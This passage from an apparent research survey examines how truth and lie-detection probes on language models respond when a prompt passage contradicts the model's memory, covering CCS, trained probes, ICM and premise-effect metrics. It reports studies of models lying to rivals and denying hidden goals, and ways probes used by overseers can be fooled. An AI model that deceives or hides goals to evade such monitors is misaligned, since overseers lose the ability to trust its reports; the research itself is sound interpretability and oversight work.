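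The planted passages in the previous section are not quite fiction. In the *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis describes a storyteller as purporting to tell the truth about things they know. Readers of a novel recognise this as a pretence. A false encyclopedia paragraph also purports to be true, but nothing marks the pretence for a model that reads it.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's work on conversation suggests that a reader can also go along with a false claim by presupposing it. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) describes presupposing something as taking it for granted, or at least acting as if one did, as background the participants share. People often do this with claims they don't believe. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "How old is he?" Bob may simply give the baby's age, accepting for the purposes of the conversation that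 the baby is a boy without believing it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define acceptance in this sense as treating a proposition as true regardless of whether one believes it.

A model that answers "London" might likewise have changed its belief or only accepted the passage for the sake of the task, and a probe that favours London could be detecting either. Stalnaker also notes that even the most closed-minded listener who hears a remark learns that somebody has made it. Similarly, a model that entirely rejects the passage could still represent that the passage names London, and a probe could detect that too.

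Two results show that this distinction matters for language models. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave models sentences of the form "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models accepted such a sentence much more readily when the speaker was reading its first half aloud from a worksheet than when the speaker was asserting it. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and found that many existing probes failed to flag the characters' false statements.

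### Probability with and without the passage

The same distinctions can be put in terms of probability. Let H be "London is the capital of France" and let S be "this passage states that London is the capital of France." P(H), the probability of H before reading, is close to zero. If the reader simply assumes that the passage is true, the probability of H is 1. A reader who treats the passage as evidence wants P(H | S), the probability of H given that the passage states it. By Bayes' rule this is

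P(H | S) = P(S | H) P(H) / [P(S | H) P(H) + P(S | not H) P(not H)]

Suppose a passage would state a claim with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.001 if it were false. If a reader starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that London is the capital of France, a passage saying so raises it to only about 8 per cent. If the claim is that a certain politician is now the president, and the reader starts at 5 per cent, an equally reliable report raises it to about 98 per cent. An ideal reader would therefore reject the London passage and believe the news report, using the same rule for both.

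Schouten and colleagues distinguish two simpler ways in which a model might handle a premise Q when judging a hypothesis H. It could assume that whatever the prompt asserts is true. Or it could ignore the assertion and use its own degree of belief in Q, so its judgment of H would be the same whether the prompt called Q correct or incorrect. The ideal reader gives the assertion some weight but doesn't treat it as conclusive. A later section covers how probes behave when researchers add or negate a premise.

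In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) leave open whether to require a model's beliefs to update by Bayes' rule within a single prompt. They suggest that some beliefs should perhaps stay stable when new information arrives.

### Faithful or correct

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use "truthfulness" in two senses in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. Factuality is agreement with world knowledge, and contextual truthfulness is agreement with a source in the prompt. They note that following a false context faithfully is acceptable as contextual truthfulness but not as factuality. An accurate summary of the London passage, for instance, names London as the capital.

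They also report that probes trained on plain factual statements work on questions about a supplied passage. One test used school science questions with supporting texts, which presumably agree with the facts. On these questions, a probe for factuality and a probe for faithfulness would get the same score, so the result doesn't show that one direction tracks both.

### Why coherence cannot single out truth

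Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the consistency requirement in CCS can't identify truth, however well a probe meets it. For any proposition A, the probability of A and the probability of "not A" add up to 1. Let A be "x is true and commonly believed", and write B(x) for "x is commonly believed". Then

Pr(x and B(x)) + Pr(not x, or not B(x)) = 1

Any other property, such as "easy to verify online", also works in place of B. Further rules of probability would exclude some properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann think they would not come close to singling out truth.

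The argument has a small gap. CCS compares the score of x with the score of "not x", but the second term above is about "not x, or not B(x)". If x is true but few people believe it, a probe for "true and commonly believed" would give 0 to both x and its negation, and the consistency term would penalise the probe. Such pairs are rare in datasets of well-known facts, so the penalty would hardly matter in practice.

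Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper gives an example without this gap, the property "true at world w", where w is any possible world. In a possible world, exactly one of x and "not x" is true, and sentences joined by "and" or "or" follow the usual rules. If w is one of the worlds in which Lewis would place the London passage, then "London is the capital of France" is true at w and "Paris is the capital of France" is false. A probe for truth at w would therefore score the London sentence above the Paris one while satisfying every law of logic and probability, so adding more logical constraints to CCS can't rule it out.

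The 2023 paper also describes a cruder failure. Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on LLaMA-30B with simple sentences paired with their negations. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. At the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for the plain sentences and 0.035 for the negated ones, although about half of each were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers had normalised the two groups to remove this difference.

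Bao and colleagues reply that failures on negation come more from the model than from the probe. They used supervised probes, which Levinstein and Herrmann had also found to fail on negated sentences. Probes trained on affirmative sentences transferred to negated ones on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, but on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is lenient, but the trend is still a good reason not to generalise from the older models. The trend doesn't answer the argument about possible worlds, since a more capable model may represent the world of the passage as clearly as the real one.

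Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate on facts the model should know, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. The 2023 paper illustrates the last requirement with a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster does very well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the reversed predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, since he trades on the opposite. Similarly, a probe might recover Paris from activations that the model uses only to produce London.

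Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing the activations and watching the output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a probe could read the colour of the piece on a given square. When researchers altered the activations to encode the other colour, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The change in moves is better evidence that the network represents the colour than the probe's accuracy alone.

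However, none of the four requirements automatically excludes a passage-tracking probe. Its outputs can be coherent and uniform, and a model that answers from documents uses what they contain. The accuracy requirement would exclude it only if the test set included conflict items with world labels, and an experimenter who includes them has already chosen which label the probe should follow.

### Knowing falsehoods

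Work on lie detection avoids some of these difficulties by asking whether a model asserts something it believes to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call such a statement a knowing falsehood. They count a model as believing a statement in a given context if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the result of a tool the model has used.
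- Some pressure in the context pushes the model to deny the statement, and with the pressure removed it affirms the statement with high probability.
- Training instilled the belief, because the model could not have done well on its training data without it.

A falsehood is contextual if the context establishes the belief, and anyone can identify it from the transcript. All other falsehoods are introspective, since identifying them requires knowledge about the model. Well-known facts are a special case of the third condition. Hollinsworth and colleagues call falsehoods about them pseudo-contextual, because one can assume any competent model knows these facts.

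A knowing falsehood can be true by this definition, because only the model's belief counts. In the France example, both answers can count as knowing falsehoods. The passage is arguably clear evidence for London, so a model that answers "Paris" asserts a contextual falsehood. But training instilled the belief that Paris is the capital, so a model that answers "London" asserts a pseudo-contextual falsehood. Any one condition is enough for belief, and the definition doesn't specify which takes priority when they disagree. One could reply that a passage contradicting such a familiar fact is not clear evidence, but then the label depends on the model's memory as well as the transcript.

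This matters less for the cases the definition was written for, such as an agent that misreports a tool's output. Probes trained mainly on contextual falsehoods can also still detect introspective ones. Cooney's *Did you lie?* (2026) had found that lie-detection probes became much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and concluded that they could not support confident claims about what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a larger, more varied dataset and more complex probes, and did much better in Cooney's setting. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying, and the probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. So beliefs established by context and beliefs instilled by training seem to share something in the activations. The test didn't address what a probe does when the two contradict each other.

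### Which label for which purpose

The passage label is the right one for checking whether a summary or a search-based answer sticks to its documents. A probe that favours London after the London passage is then working correctly, but what it measures would be better called "faithfulness" than "truth".

The memory label suits a researcher who wants to know whether a passage or an instruction has made a model assert something it would otherwise deny. It works for this purpose even when the memory is wrong. Ren and colleagues distinguish honesty (whether a statement matches the model's belief) from accuracy (whether the belief matches the facts). A model that sincerely names Sydney as the capital of Australia is inaccurate but not lying. If the passage may have changed the model's belief, however, the closed-book answer is not enough to establish what the model now believes, and the researcher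 needs to test related questions with the passage still in the prompt.

An overseer who wants correct answers to questions that nobody can check needs the world label. For this purpose, a truth probe would have to favour Paris after the London passage, and Canberra after a passage that corrects the model's belief that Australia's capital is Sydney. It can do so only if the activations contain something that distinguishes the two situations, such as how firmly the model held its original answer. A probe that fails on either item is tracking something else, even if it was perfect on ordinary facts. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes may not measure truth, and suspect that the probes capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth. That overlap would be little help on questions where a model knows more than people do.

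## Which answer label-free probes recover when passage and memory disagree

An overseer who wants correct answers to questions nobody can check has no labels for training a probe, so label-free methods such as CCS are the obvious candidates. But on a conflict item, two probes that give opposite answers can both have a CCS loss of zero.

Suppose the question "Is London the capital of France?" follows the London passage. A probe that perfectly tracks the passage gives the "Yes" half of the contrast pair 1 and the "No" half 0. The consistency term is zero because the two values add up to 1, and the confidence term is zero because the smaller value is 0. A probe that perfectly tracks memory gives 0 and 1 instead, and both terms are again zero.

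Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove a much more general result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any property that some questions have and others lack, such as mentioning a river, let h be 1 for the questions that have it and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" half of each pair and 1 − h for the "No" half has zero loss, because its two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Its answer to each question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is (h + h)/2 = h, so in this example it answers "Yes" to exactly the questions that mention a river.

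They also prove a version of the result for imperfect probes. With the symmetric confidence term, reversing a probe's outputs for a pair doesn't change that pair's loss, so reversing them on any set of questions doesn't change the total loss. If a probe tracks the model's memory, reversing its outputs only on the questions where memory and passage disagree produces a probe that tracks the passage and has the same total loss.

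The theorems show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. A linear probe may be unable to compute them, and training may not find them. A real probe also never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the loss is lower for whichever feature moves the activations further. Suppose that agreement with the passage shifts an activation by 3 along one direction, and agreement with memory shifts it by 1 along another. With weights of length 1, the passage-tracking probe outputs 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of about 0.002. The memory-tracking probe outputs 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of about 0.07. Which answer CCS recovers therefore depends on the model and the prompts, and has to be determined by experiment.

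### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested label-free methods by adding distracting features to prompts. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. The top principal component sorted the prompts by the random word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, often with 100 per cent accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting points.

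This is puzzling because both halves of a contrast pair end in the same random word, so its effect should cancel out. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues suggest that a model also represents combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana", which differ between the halves.

An experiment with a fictional expert is closer to a knowledge conflict. The prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews whom everyone copied, then gave a review and a randomly chosen opinion attributed to her. The label-free methods mostly recovered Alice's opinion. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and became similarly clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

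This doesn't show that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could be detecting whether the last word of the prompt matches the word in Alice's opinion. Similarly, a probe that favours London after the London passage may only be detecting that the name in the question also appears in the passage. The prompt also said that everyone copied Alice, so a model that predicts text should predict that the next speaker will agree with her, and a probe that tracks the model's answer would give the same result.

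In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic but refused to say that any text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues used texts about other topics as anchor items to set the sign of each probe. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on companies while doing well on the other topics, but the top principal component mostly identified companies correctly. This result may be specific to Chinchilla, since Laurito and colleagues found high accuracy throughout when they tried the experiment on three other models.

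### When the two labels are exact opposites

Alice's opinion of a film was random, so it was right about half the time. In a dataset made entirely of swapped-name passages about facts the model knows, the passage is always wrong, which creates a problem with the probe's sign.

Let s be +1 if the passage supports answering "Yes" to a question and −1 if it supports "No", and let m be the corresponding value for the model's memory. If every item is a conflict and every question names one of the two rival answers, then m = −s for every question. For example, if the passage says London and the model remembers Paris, a question naming London has s = +1 and m = −1, and a question naming Paris has s = −1 and m = +1.

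Let d be the normalised "Yes" activation minus the normalised "No" activation. A direction w sorts the items by the passage if w · d always has the same sign as s. Then (−w) · d always has the same sign as −s, which is m, so the memory-tracking probe is the passage-tracking probe with its sign flipped.

When the passage and world labels disagree on every item, a probe that matches one label on a fraction a of the items matches the other on 1 − a. A probe that tracks the passage perfectly therefore scores 0 per cent against the world label. An experimenter who keeps whichever sign scores better, as Burns and colleagues did, would flip it and report 100 per cent, making it look like a perfect truth probe.

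Setting the sign on anchor items prevents this, but the result needs careful interpretation if the probe was fitted only on conflict items. In the earlier example, agreement with the passage shifts an activation by 3 and agreement with memory shifts it by 1. If the two directions are at right angles, the half "Is London the capital of France? Yes", which agrees with the passage but not with memory, lies at (3, −1), and the "No" half lies at (−3, 1). The Paris question gives the same two points with "Yes" and "No" swapped. All the data therefore lie on one line, and the top principal component is w = (3, −1), a mixture of the two features.

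The anchor "Is Rome the capital of Italy? Yes" agrees with both the passage and memory, so it lies at (3, 1), and its position along w is 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8. This is the same end as London, so the experimenter concludes that the probe tracks the passage. If the shifts had been 1 and 3 instead, w would have been (1, −3) and the anchor would have been at 1 − 9 = −8, the same end as Paris. If the shifts had been equal, the anchor would have been at 0 and could not have determined the sign. Anchors used only to set the sign therefore show which feature is stronger. To find a separate direction for memory, the experimenter must also include anchors in the data used to fit the probe, so that the two features don't always move in opposite directions.

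### Sixty conflict items and forty anchors

Suppose a test set has 60 conflict items and 40 anchor items, and the model's memory is correct on all of them. Each item is a yes-or-no question about one candidate answer. By the world label, perfect probes would score as follows:

| Probe | Anchor items correct | Conflict items correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage-tracking | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 40% |
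| Passage-tracking, sign reversed | 0 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 60% |
| Memory-tracking | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 100% |
| Memory-tracking, sign reversed | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0% |

An experimenter who picks the sign by overall accuracy will reverse the passage-tracking probe and report 60 per cent accuracy. The reversed probe is wrong about every ordinary fact in the set, including that Rome is the capital of Italy, but its score makes it look like a weak truth probe. With 50 ordinary items and 50 conflict items, the passage-tracking probe would score 50 per cent with either sign and would appear to have found nothing.

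Using the anchors to set the probe's sign and scoring them separately from the conflict items solves this problem. The passage-tracking probe then scores 100 per cent on the anchors and 0 per cent on the conflict items, which distinguishes it from a weak truth probe or a random one.

Even without anchors, third candidates help distinguish a reversed passage-tracking probe from a memory-tracking one. Suppose 30 questions like "Is Rome the capital of France?" are added after the London passage. The answer is "No" whether judged by the passage, the facts or the model's memory. The reversed passage-tracking probe answers "Yes" to all of them, so it gets 60 of the 90 questions right, while a memory-tracking probe gets all 90. Ideally, some third candidates should be names that the passage mentions in another role, because otherwise a probe that responds to any name in the passage would look like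 a passage-tracking one.

Adding third candidates also makes "No" the correct answer more often, and CCS was designed for balanced data. An excess of "No" answers may do little harm, though. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that CCS and the top principal component did at least about as well when every solution in a set of maths problems was wrong as when half were right. Both methods did much worse when every solution was right. The first result surprised the researchers, because normalisation should remove the truth signal whether the solutions are all wrong or all right.

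### A professor's answer and political leaning

Canavan and colleagues also tested what happens when something other than truth stands out in the data. They compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, including CCS and the top principal component. They also tried bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, then labels more with those labels in its prompt, and repeats this for several rounds. They trained "easy-to-hard" probes on labelled statements that compare two numbers, hoping the probes would also work on harder questions.

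One test used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which was more correct. A modified prompt added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the result of one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. When one solution had unusual punctuation instead, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when it had an unusual tense, most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer stands out more to the model than these changes do.

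The professor was right half the time, so the test was in effect half anchors and half conflict items. A probe that tracked the professor perfectly would have scored 50 per cent with either sign. A fall of about 10 points suggests that most methods mixed the two features or followed the professor on only some of the problems. A paragraph asserting a falsehood might have a larger effect than this one hesitant sentence, but the experiment doesn't test that.

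Another test used LIAR, a set of political statements rated by fact-checkers. Each statement also has a label for its political leaning, which is uncorrelated with whether it is true. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual correctness, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still matched political leaning better, except those from one kind of ensemble. This may be partly because Llama 3.1 8B doesn't know whether many of the statements are true, since the methods gave it no chance to reason before answering.

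Conflict sets also tend to include questions to which the model has no firm answer, and label-free methods seem bad at flagging those. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct label, and ran the methods on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Ideally, the maths scores would spread out towards true and false, while the opinion scores would stay in the middle. They measured the maths scores' share of the overall variance, which would be 50 per cent if the two sets of scores had the same distribution. The share was below 60 per cent for every label-free and easy-to-hard method. If this carries over to knowledge conflicts, a confident score for London is no evidence that the model had any memory for the passage to contradict.

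### Ensembles and cluster normalisation

Even if the most prominent feature is not truth, another direction might represent it, so Canavan and colleagues also combined up to 256 probes, using either random directions or principal components. They weighted the probes in one of two ways. Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time, reversing any that disagrees with the running total on more than half of the examples. The other scheme gives more weight to probes that do well on an easy labelled set.

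On LIAR, only the ensembles of principal components produced labels that did not favour political leaning over factual correctness. In general, the ensembles only partly made up for the loss of accuracy. Consensus weighting seems unlikely to help when most of the prominent directions respond to the passage, because the consensus would then be the passage answer. An easy labelled set can help determine the probe's sign, but if its statements come without passages, or with passages that are all true, it gives no reason to prefer a probe that tracks memory over one that tracks the passage.

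Laurito and colleagues use cluster normalisation to try to remove the distracting feature before fitting the probe. They first average the two halves of each contrast pair. This should cancel whatever differs between the halves, including truth, and leave what they share, such as the word "Banana". They then group similar averages into clusters and apply the usual normalisation within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset. The table gives accuracy on the film reviews for Mistral-7B.

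| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random word | Top principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% |

Logistic regression trained with labels scored 94 per cent on the random-word data and 85 per cent on the data with Alice's opinion. The gains from cluster normalisation are substantial, but they may not carry over to other cues. Canavan and colleagues saw no appreciable improvement when they tried the method on the maths problems with a professor's answer.

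On a dataset made only of conflict items, cluster normalisation could even remove the signal the experimenter is looking for. Suppose one cluster contains the questions to which the passage supports "Yes". Every "Yes" half in that cluster agrees with the passage and contradicts the model's memory. Subtracting the cluster's average removes agreement with the passage, as intended, but it also removes agreement with memory. If the cluster also contains anchors, agreement with memory varies within it, so the subtraction does not remove it.

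Laurito and colleagues say that their method, cluster normalisation, doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it is simulating. They asked Mistral-7B about common misconceptions, with and without an introduction that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. The introduction raised the accuracy of CCS from 66 to 76 per cent, and cluster normalisation made almost no difference to either figure. Logistic regression scored 81 per cent both times, so the information was present even without the introduction.

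### Looking for competing features

A CCS run returns one direction and gives no indication of what else was in the data. Schouten and Bloem reformulated the method so that it returns a ranked list of directions instead. For a direction v of length 1, let a be the position of a normalised "Yes" half along v, and b the position of the matching "No" half. In one version of their method, the score of v is

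−2 × (the sum of a × b over all pairs)

A pair adds 2 to a direction's score if its halves lie at 1 and −1 along that direction, and subtracts 2 if both lie at 1. The direction with the highest score is the one along which the halves are most strongly opposed. The next direction has the highest score among those at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of a standard eigenvalue problem, and their scores are the eigenvalues. The calculation has no random starting point, so it always gives the same answer. The method was as accurate as CCS on datasets where CCS was reliable.

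If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the contrast pairs probably differ in only one important way. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for a set of product reviews. On COPA, a set of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of another, two eigenvalues stood out. The direction with the largest eigenvalue tracked whether the event was pleasant or unpleasant, as in a choice between "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him," and its accuracy was no better than chance. The second direction was 70 per cent accurate, slightly better than the best of thirty CCS runs (68 per cent).

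In a knowledge conflict, the competing features would be agreement with the passage and agreement with memory. If the data include both anchors and conflict items, we would hope to see two large eigenvalues and could then check how each direction behaves on the conflict items. But if all the items are conflicts, the two features always move in opposite directions, as in the example with (3, −1), and contribute only one large eigenvalue. The data would then appear to isolate a single feature, which an experimenter might take for truth.

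### Internal coherence maximization

The other main label-free approach works with the model's predictions instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of true and false labels that fit together according to the model. For a labelled dataset D, the score is

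U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each example's label when given the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts logical inconsistencies, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled true. The constant α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to consistency.

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and fixes any inconsistencies. It keeps the change if the score rises, and if the score falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

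On three benchmarks, ICM did much better than CCS, even though Wen and colleagues used whichever of CCS's two signs scored better. ICM scored 77 per cent against 67 on maths solutions, 91 against 63 on common misconceptions, and 68 against 53 on which of two chatbot replies was better. On the maths and the misconceptions, it came within about a point of training on the correct labels. Wen and colleagues also tested an arbitrary concept they had made up, a preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance, as they intended.

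None of the benchmarks included a passage that contradicted the model's memory. ICM's consistency check accepts London as true and Paris as false, or the reverse, so the choice would depend on mutual predictability. ICM has an advantage over CCS here because its labels are the words "True" and "False", which already mean something to the model. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. So on a set made only of conflict items, ICM's choice between London and Paris would reflect what the model tends to call true after reading the passage, not an arbitrary sign.

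*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that coherent but false sets of labels, such as those of a conspiracy theory, should get lower coherence scores from the start because they mostly contradict what the model learned in training. This is plausible when the model judges a false theory without a document, but less convincing when it is given a passage, because models also learn in training that text usually agrees with what came just before it. The rule "true means that the passage supports it" is also easy to infer from a few labelled examples and apply to new ones, so labels that follow it should score well on mutual predictability.

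### What to expect from swapped-name passages

A search of research preprints found no test of CCS or ICM on passages made by entity substitution, but it did not cover blogs or forums. In the closest published experiment, Schouten and colleagues ran CCS and a variant of it on sentences that followed a supporting or contradicting premise. The next section covers their results, along with those for trained probes. Burns and colleagues found that prefixes containing absurd answers had little effect on CCS, but those answers were to other questions, so the prefixes gave no competing answer to the question being tested.

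Related results suggest that CCS and the top principal component would usually recover the passage answer when a base model is given a coherent passage. Most label-free probes on Chinchilla recovered Alice's opinion when it was stated in a single sentence, and a passage usually makes its claim more fully. Models also tend to output the passage answer after coherent passages, so a probe that tracked the model's answer would also recover it. The effect should be weaker for models trained to follow instructions, as it was for T5-FLAN-XXL, and for implausible claims that the model rejects. CCS might also recover the passage answer from some initializations and the memory answer from others, which would be hidden if only the run with the lowest loss were reported.

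The result could also depend on the layer. In Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, some models lied to rivals. Probes trained on ally conversations ranked the true bit perfectly in some of those models' earlier layers, and reversed only in later ones. Those probes were trained with labels, and the prompt stated the true bit. In a knowledge conflict the prompt states the false answer, so probes on early layers might favour London instead of Paris. Testing only one layer could miss a change in either direction.

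ICM would probably also choose the passage answer, though the evidence is weaker than for CCS. The best available evidence comes from bootstrapped prompting, which Canavan and colleagues used as a substitute for ICM because it needs less compute and reaches similar accuracy. Bootstrapped prompting labelled LIAR statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about facts. It would be surprising if ICM chose Paris after the London passage, and this would be evidence of truth-tracking only if ICM also chose Canberra when the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong.

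## How trained truth probes respond to a contradicting premise

The labels used to train a probe specify which end of its scale means "true", but not how the probe should respond to the London passage. Schouten and colleagues studied how probes respond to context by placing one or more sentences, called premises, before the sentence the probe scores, called the hypothesis.

They tested two methods that use labels, logistic regression and the difference of class means, and two that don't, CCS and their own variant of it, contrast-consistent reflection. The variant looks for a direction along which the two halves of each contrast pair are mirror images. They added it because CCS did not reliably reach a good solution on their data. The models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). The 2025 conference version has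 new results for one dataset but covers the same four models.

### Premises the prompt affirms or denies

EntailmentBank is a set of school science questions, each with facts that support the right answer. One question asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. The premise in the prompt is that the statement "December is during the winter for New York" is correct, and the hypothesis is that "December" is the correct answer. The premise supports this hypothesis and contradicts the one that names June. The researchers denied the premise by changing only the word "correct" in it to "incorrect". In this experiment, the denied premise most resembles the London passage because it contradicts a fact that the model probably knows.

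The other dataset, SNLI, consists of picture descriptions like the one about the children in the water. The model has no stored knowledge of the pictures for a denied premise to contradict, so the denial only removes a description.

Schouten and colleagues trained two versions of each probe, one on hypotheses alone and one on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. The first version tests whether the model represents knowledge from training separately from information in the prompt. If the model represented the two in orthogonal directions, premises should not change the output of a probe trained on hypotheses alone.

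### The premise effect and the four errors

Let p(h) be the probe's output for a hypothesis without a premise, p(h; q⁺) its output after an affirmed premise, and p(h; q⁻) its output after a denied one. Then

premise effect = PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

For a probe that only tracks memory, this should be close to zero, unless the premise reminds the model of something it had failed to recall. The researchers then defined four errors, each measured in multiples of the premise effect:

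- The corrupted-premise error is |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE|, where q̃ is the premise with its letters replaced at random, as in "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk."
- The unrelated-premise error is |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|, where q′ is a premise that has no bearing on the hypothesis.
- The face-value error is (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, or zero if that is negative.
- The own-view error is |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|.

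The face-value error is based on the assumption that the model accepts whatever the prompt asserts. If affirming a premise makes a hypothesis more probable, denying the premise should not, so this error measures how much the denial also raises the hypothesis's probability. The own-view error is based on the assumption that the model relies on its own judgment of the premise. Affirming and denying the premise should then give the same result, and any difference counts as error.

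A probe can't bring both the face-value error and the own-view error close to 0, because they always add up to at least 1. Let r be (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, the effect of the denied premise as a multiple of the effect of the affirmed one. The face-value error is r if r is positive and 0 otherwise, and the own-view error is |r − 1|. Suppose the probe outputs 0.5 without a premise and 0.8 after an affirmed one. If it also outputs 0.8 after a denied premise, the face-value error is 1 and the own-view error is 0. If it outputs 0.5, the errors are 0 and 1, and if it outputs 0.2, they are 0 and 2. An output of 0.9 is bad by both standards, since denying a supporting premise should never help a hypothesis more than affirming it.

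Schouten and colleagues describe the own-view standard as considering the premise and hypothesis jointly, then summing over the cases where the premise is true and where it is false. By the rules of probability, that sum is P(H), the probability of the hypothesis alone, so a perfectly coherent model that relied on its own view would show no premise effect. The standard makes more sense for a model that doesn't take a fact into account until the prompt mentions it.

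### What the probes did

The table shows results for a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B, at the layer where it was most accurate. The four middle columns give the probe's average output for hypotheses that the premise supports or contradicts.

| Data | Premises in training | Supported, premise affirmed | Supported, premise denied | Contradicted, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed | Face-value error | Own-view error |
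|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| SNLI | No | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| SNLI | Yes | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

On the science questions, even the probe trained without premises reacted to them. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the prompt lowered its output for supported hypotheses by 19 points and raised it for contradicted ones by 17. Reminding the model of a fact can't explain this, because both versions of the prompt mention the same facts. A general effect of the word "incorrect" can't explain it either, because the outputs for the two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite directions. The researchers also found no layer in Llama-2-7B where a probe did better than chance on these questions without being sensitive to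 the premises. This counts against the idea that some layer represents the model's stored knowledge unaffected by the prompt.

After a denied premise, the probe still scored the correct answer above the wrong one, 0.59 to 0.41. This does not establish that the model's memory survived the contradiction, because even a probe that tracks the passage would not necessarily switch to the wrong answer. For example, a prompt can deny that December is in New York's winter without stating that June has the shortest days.

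When the prompt called a picture description incorrect, the probe trained with premises still gave the hypotheses that the description supported an average output of 0.77. The model had no other information about the picture, so stored knowledge can't explain this result. The probe may have learned to detect whether a hypothesis matches the description, which was the same as being true in its training data because all the descriptions there were affirmed. For the probe trained without descriptions, calling a description incorrect raised the output for supported hypotheses. This probe may have learned a pattern in the wording, since other researchers had already shown that a classifier can often guess the SNLI label from the hypothesis alone.

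CCS behaved much like logistic regression when its training data included affirmed premises. On the science questions, its average output for supported hypotheses was 0.86 after affirmed premises and 0.56 after denied ones. When it was trained without premises, it was much less accurate (71 per cent at its best layer, compared with 93 for logistic regression). Its output also changed less with the premise, averaging 0.58 after affirmed premises and 0.52 after denied ones.

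### Gibberish also moves the probes

For logistic regression trained without premises on the science questions, the corrupted-premise error was 1.04 in Llama-2-7B and 1.80 in Llama-2-13B. Random letters therefore changed the probe's output about as much as a relevant premise did in the smaller model, and considerably more in the larger one. The unrelated-premise errors were 0.90 and 1.45, respectively. Training with premises reduced all four errors to between 0.48 and 0.58, still large for text that should have no effect.

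These ratios may exaggerate the problem. If a probe's output for a hypothesis is already high, a supporting premise can't raise it much, and dividing by that small effect gives a large error. The unrelated premises for the science questions were also facts that a search had ranked as possibly relevant, so some may have been relevant. But neither point explains why gibberish has any effect. An experimenter who sees a probe's output for Paris fall after the London passage therefore needs to check whether an irrelevant passage of the same length also lowers it.

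### The effect of instruction tuning

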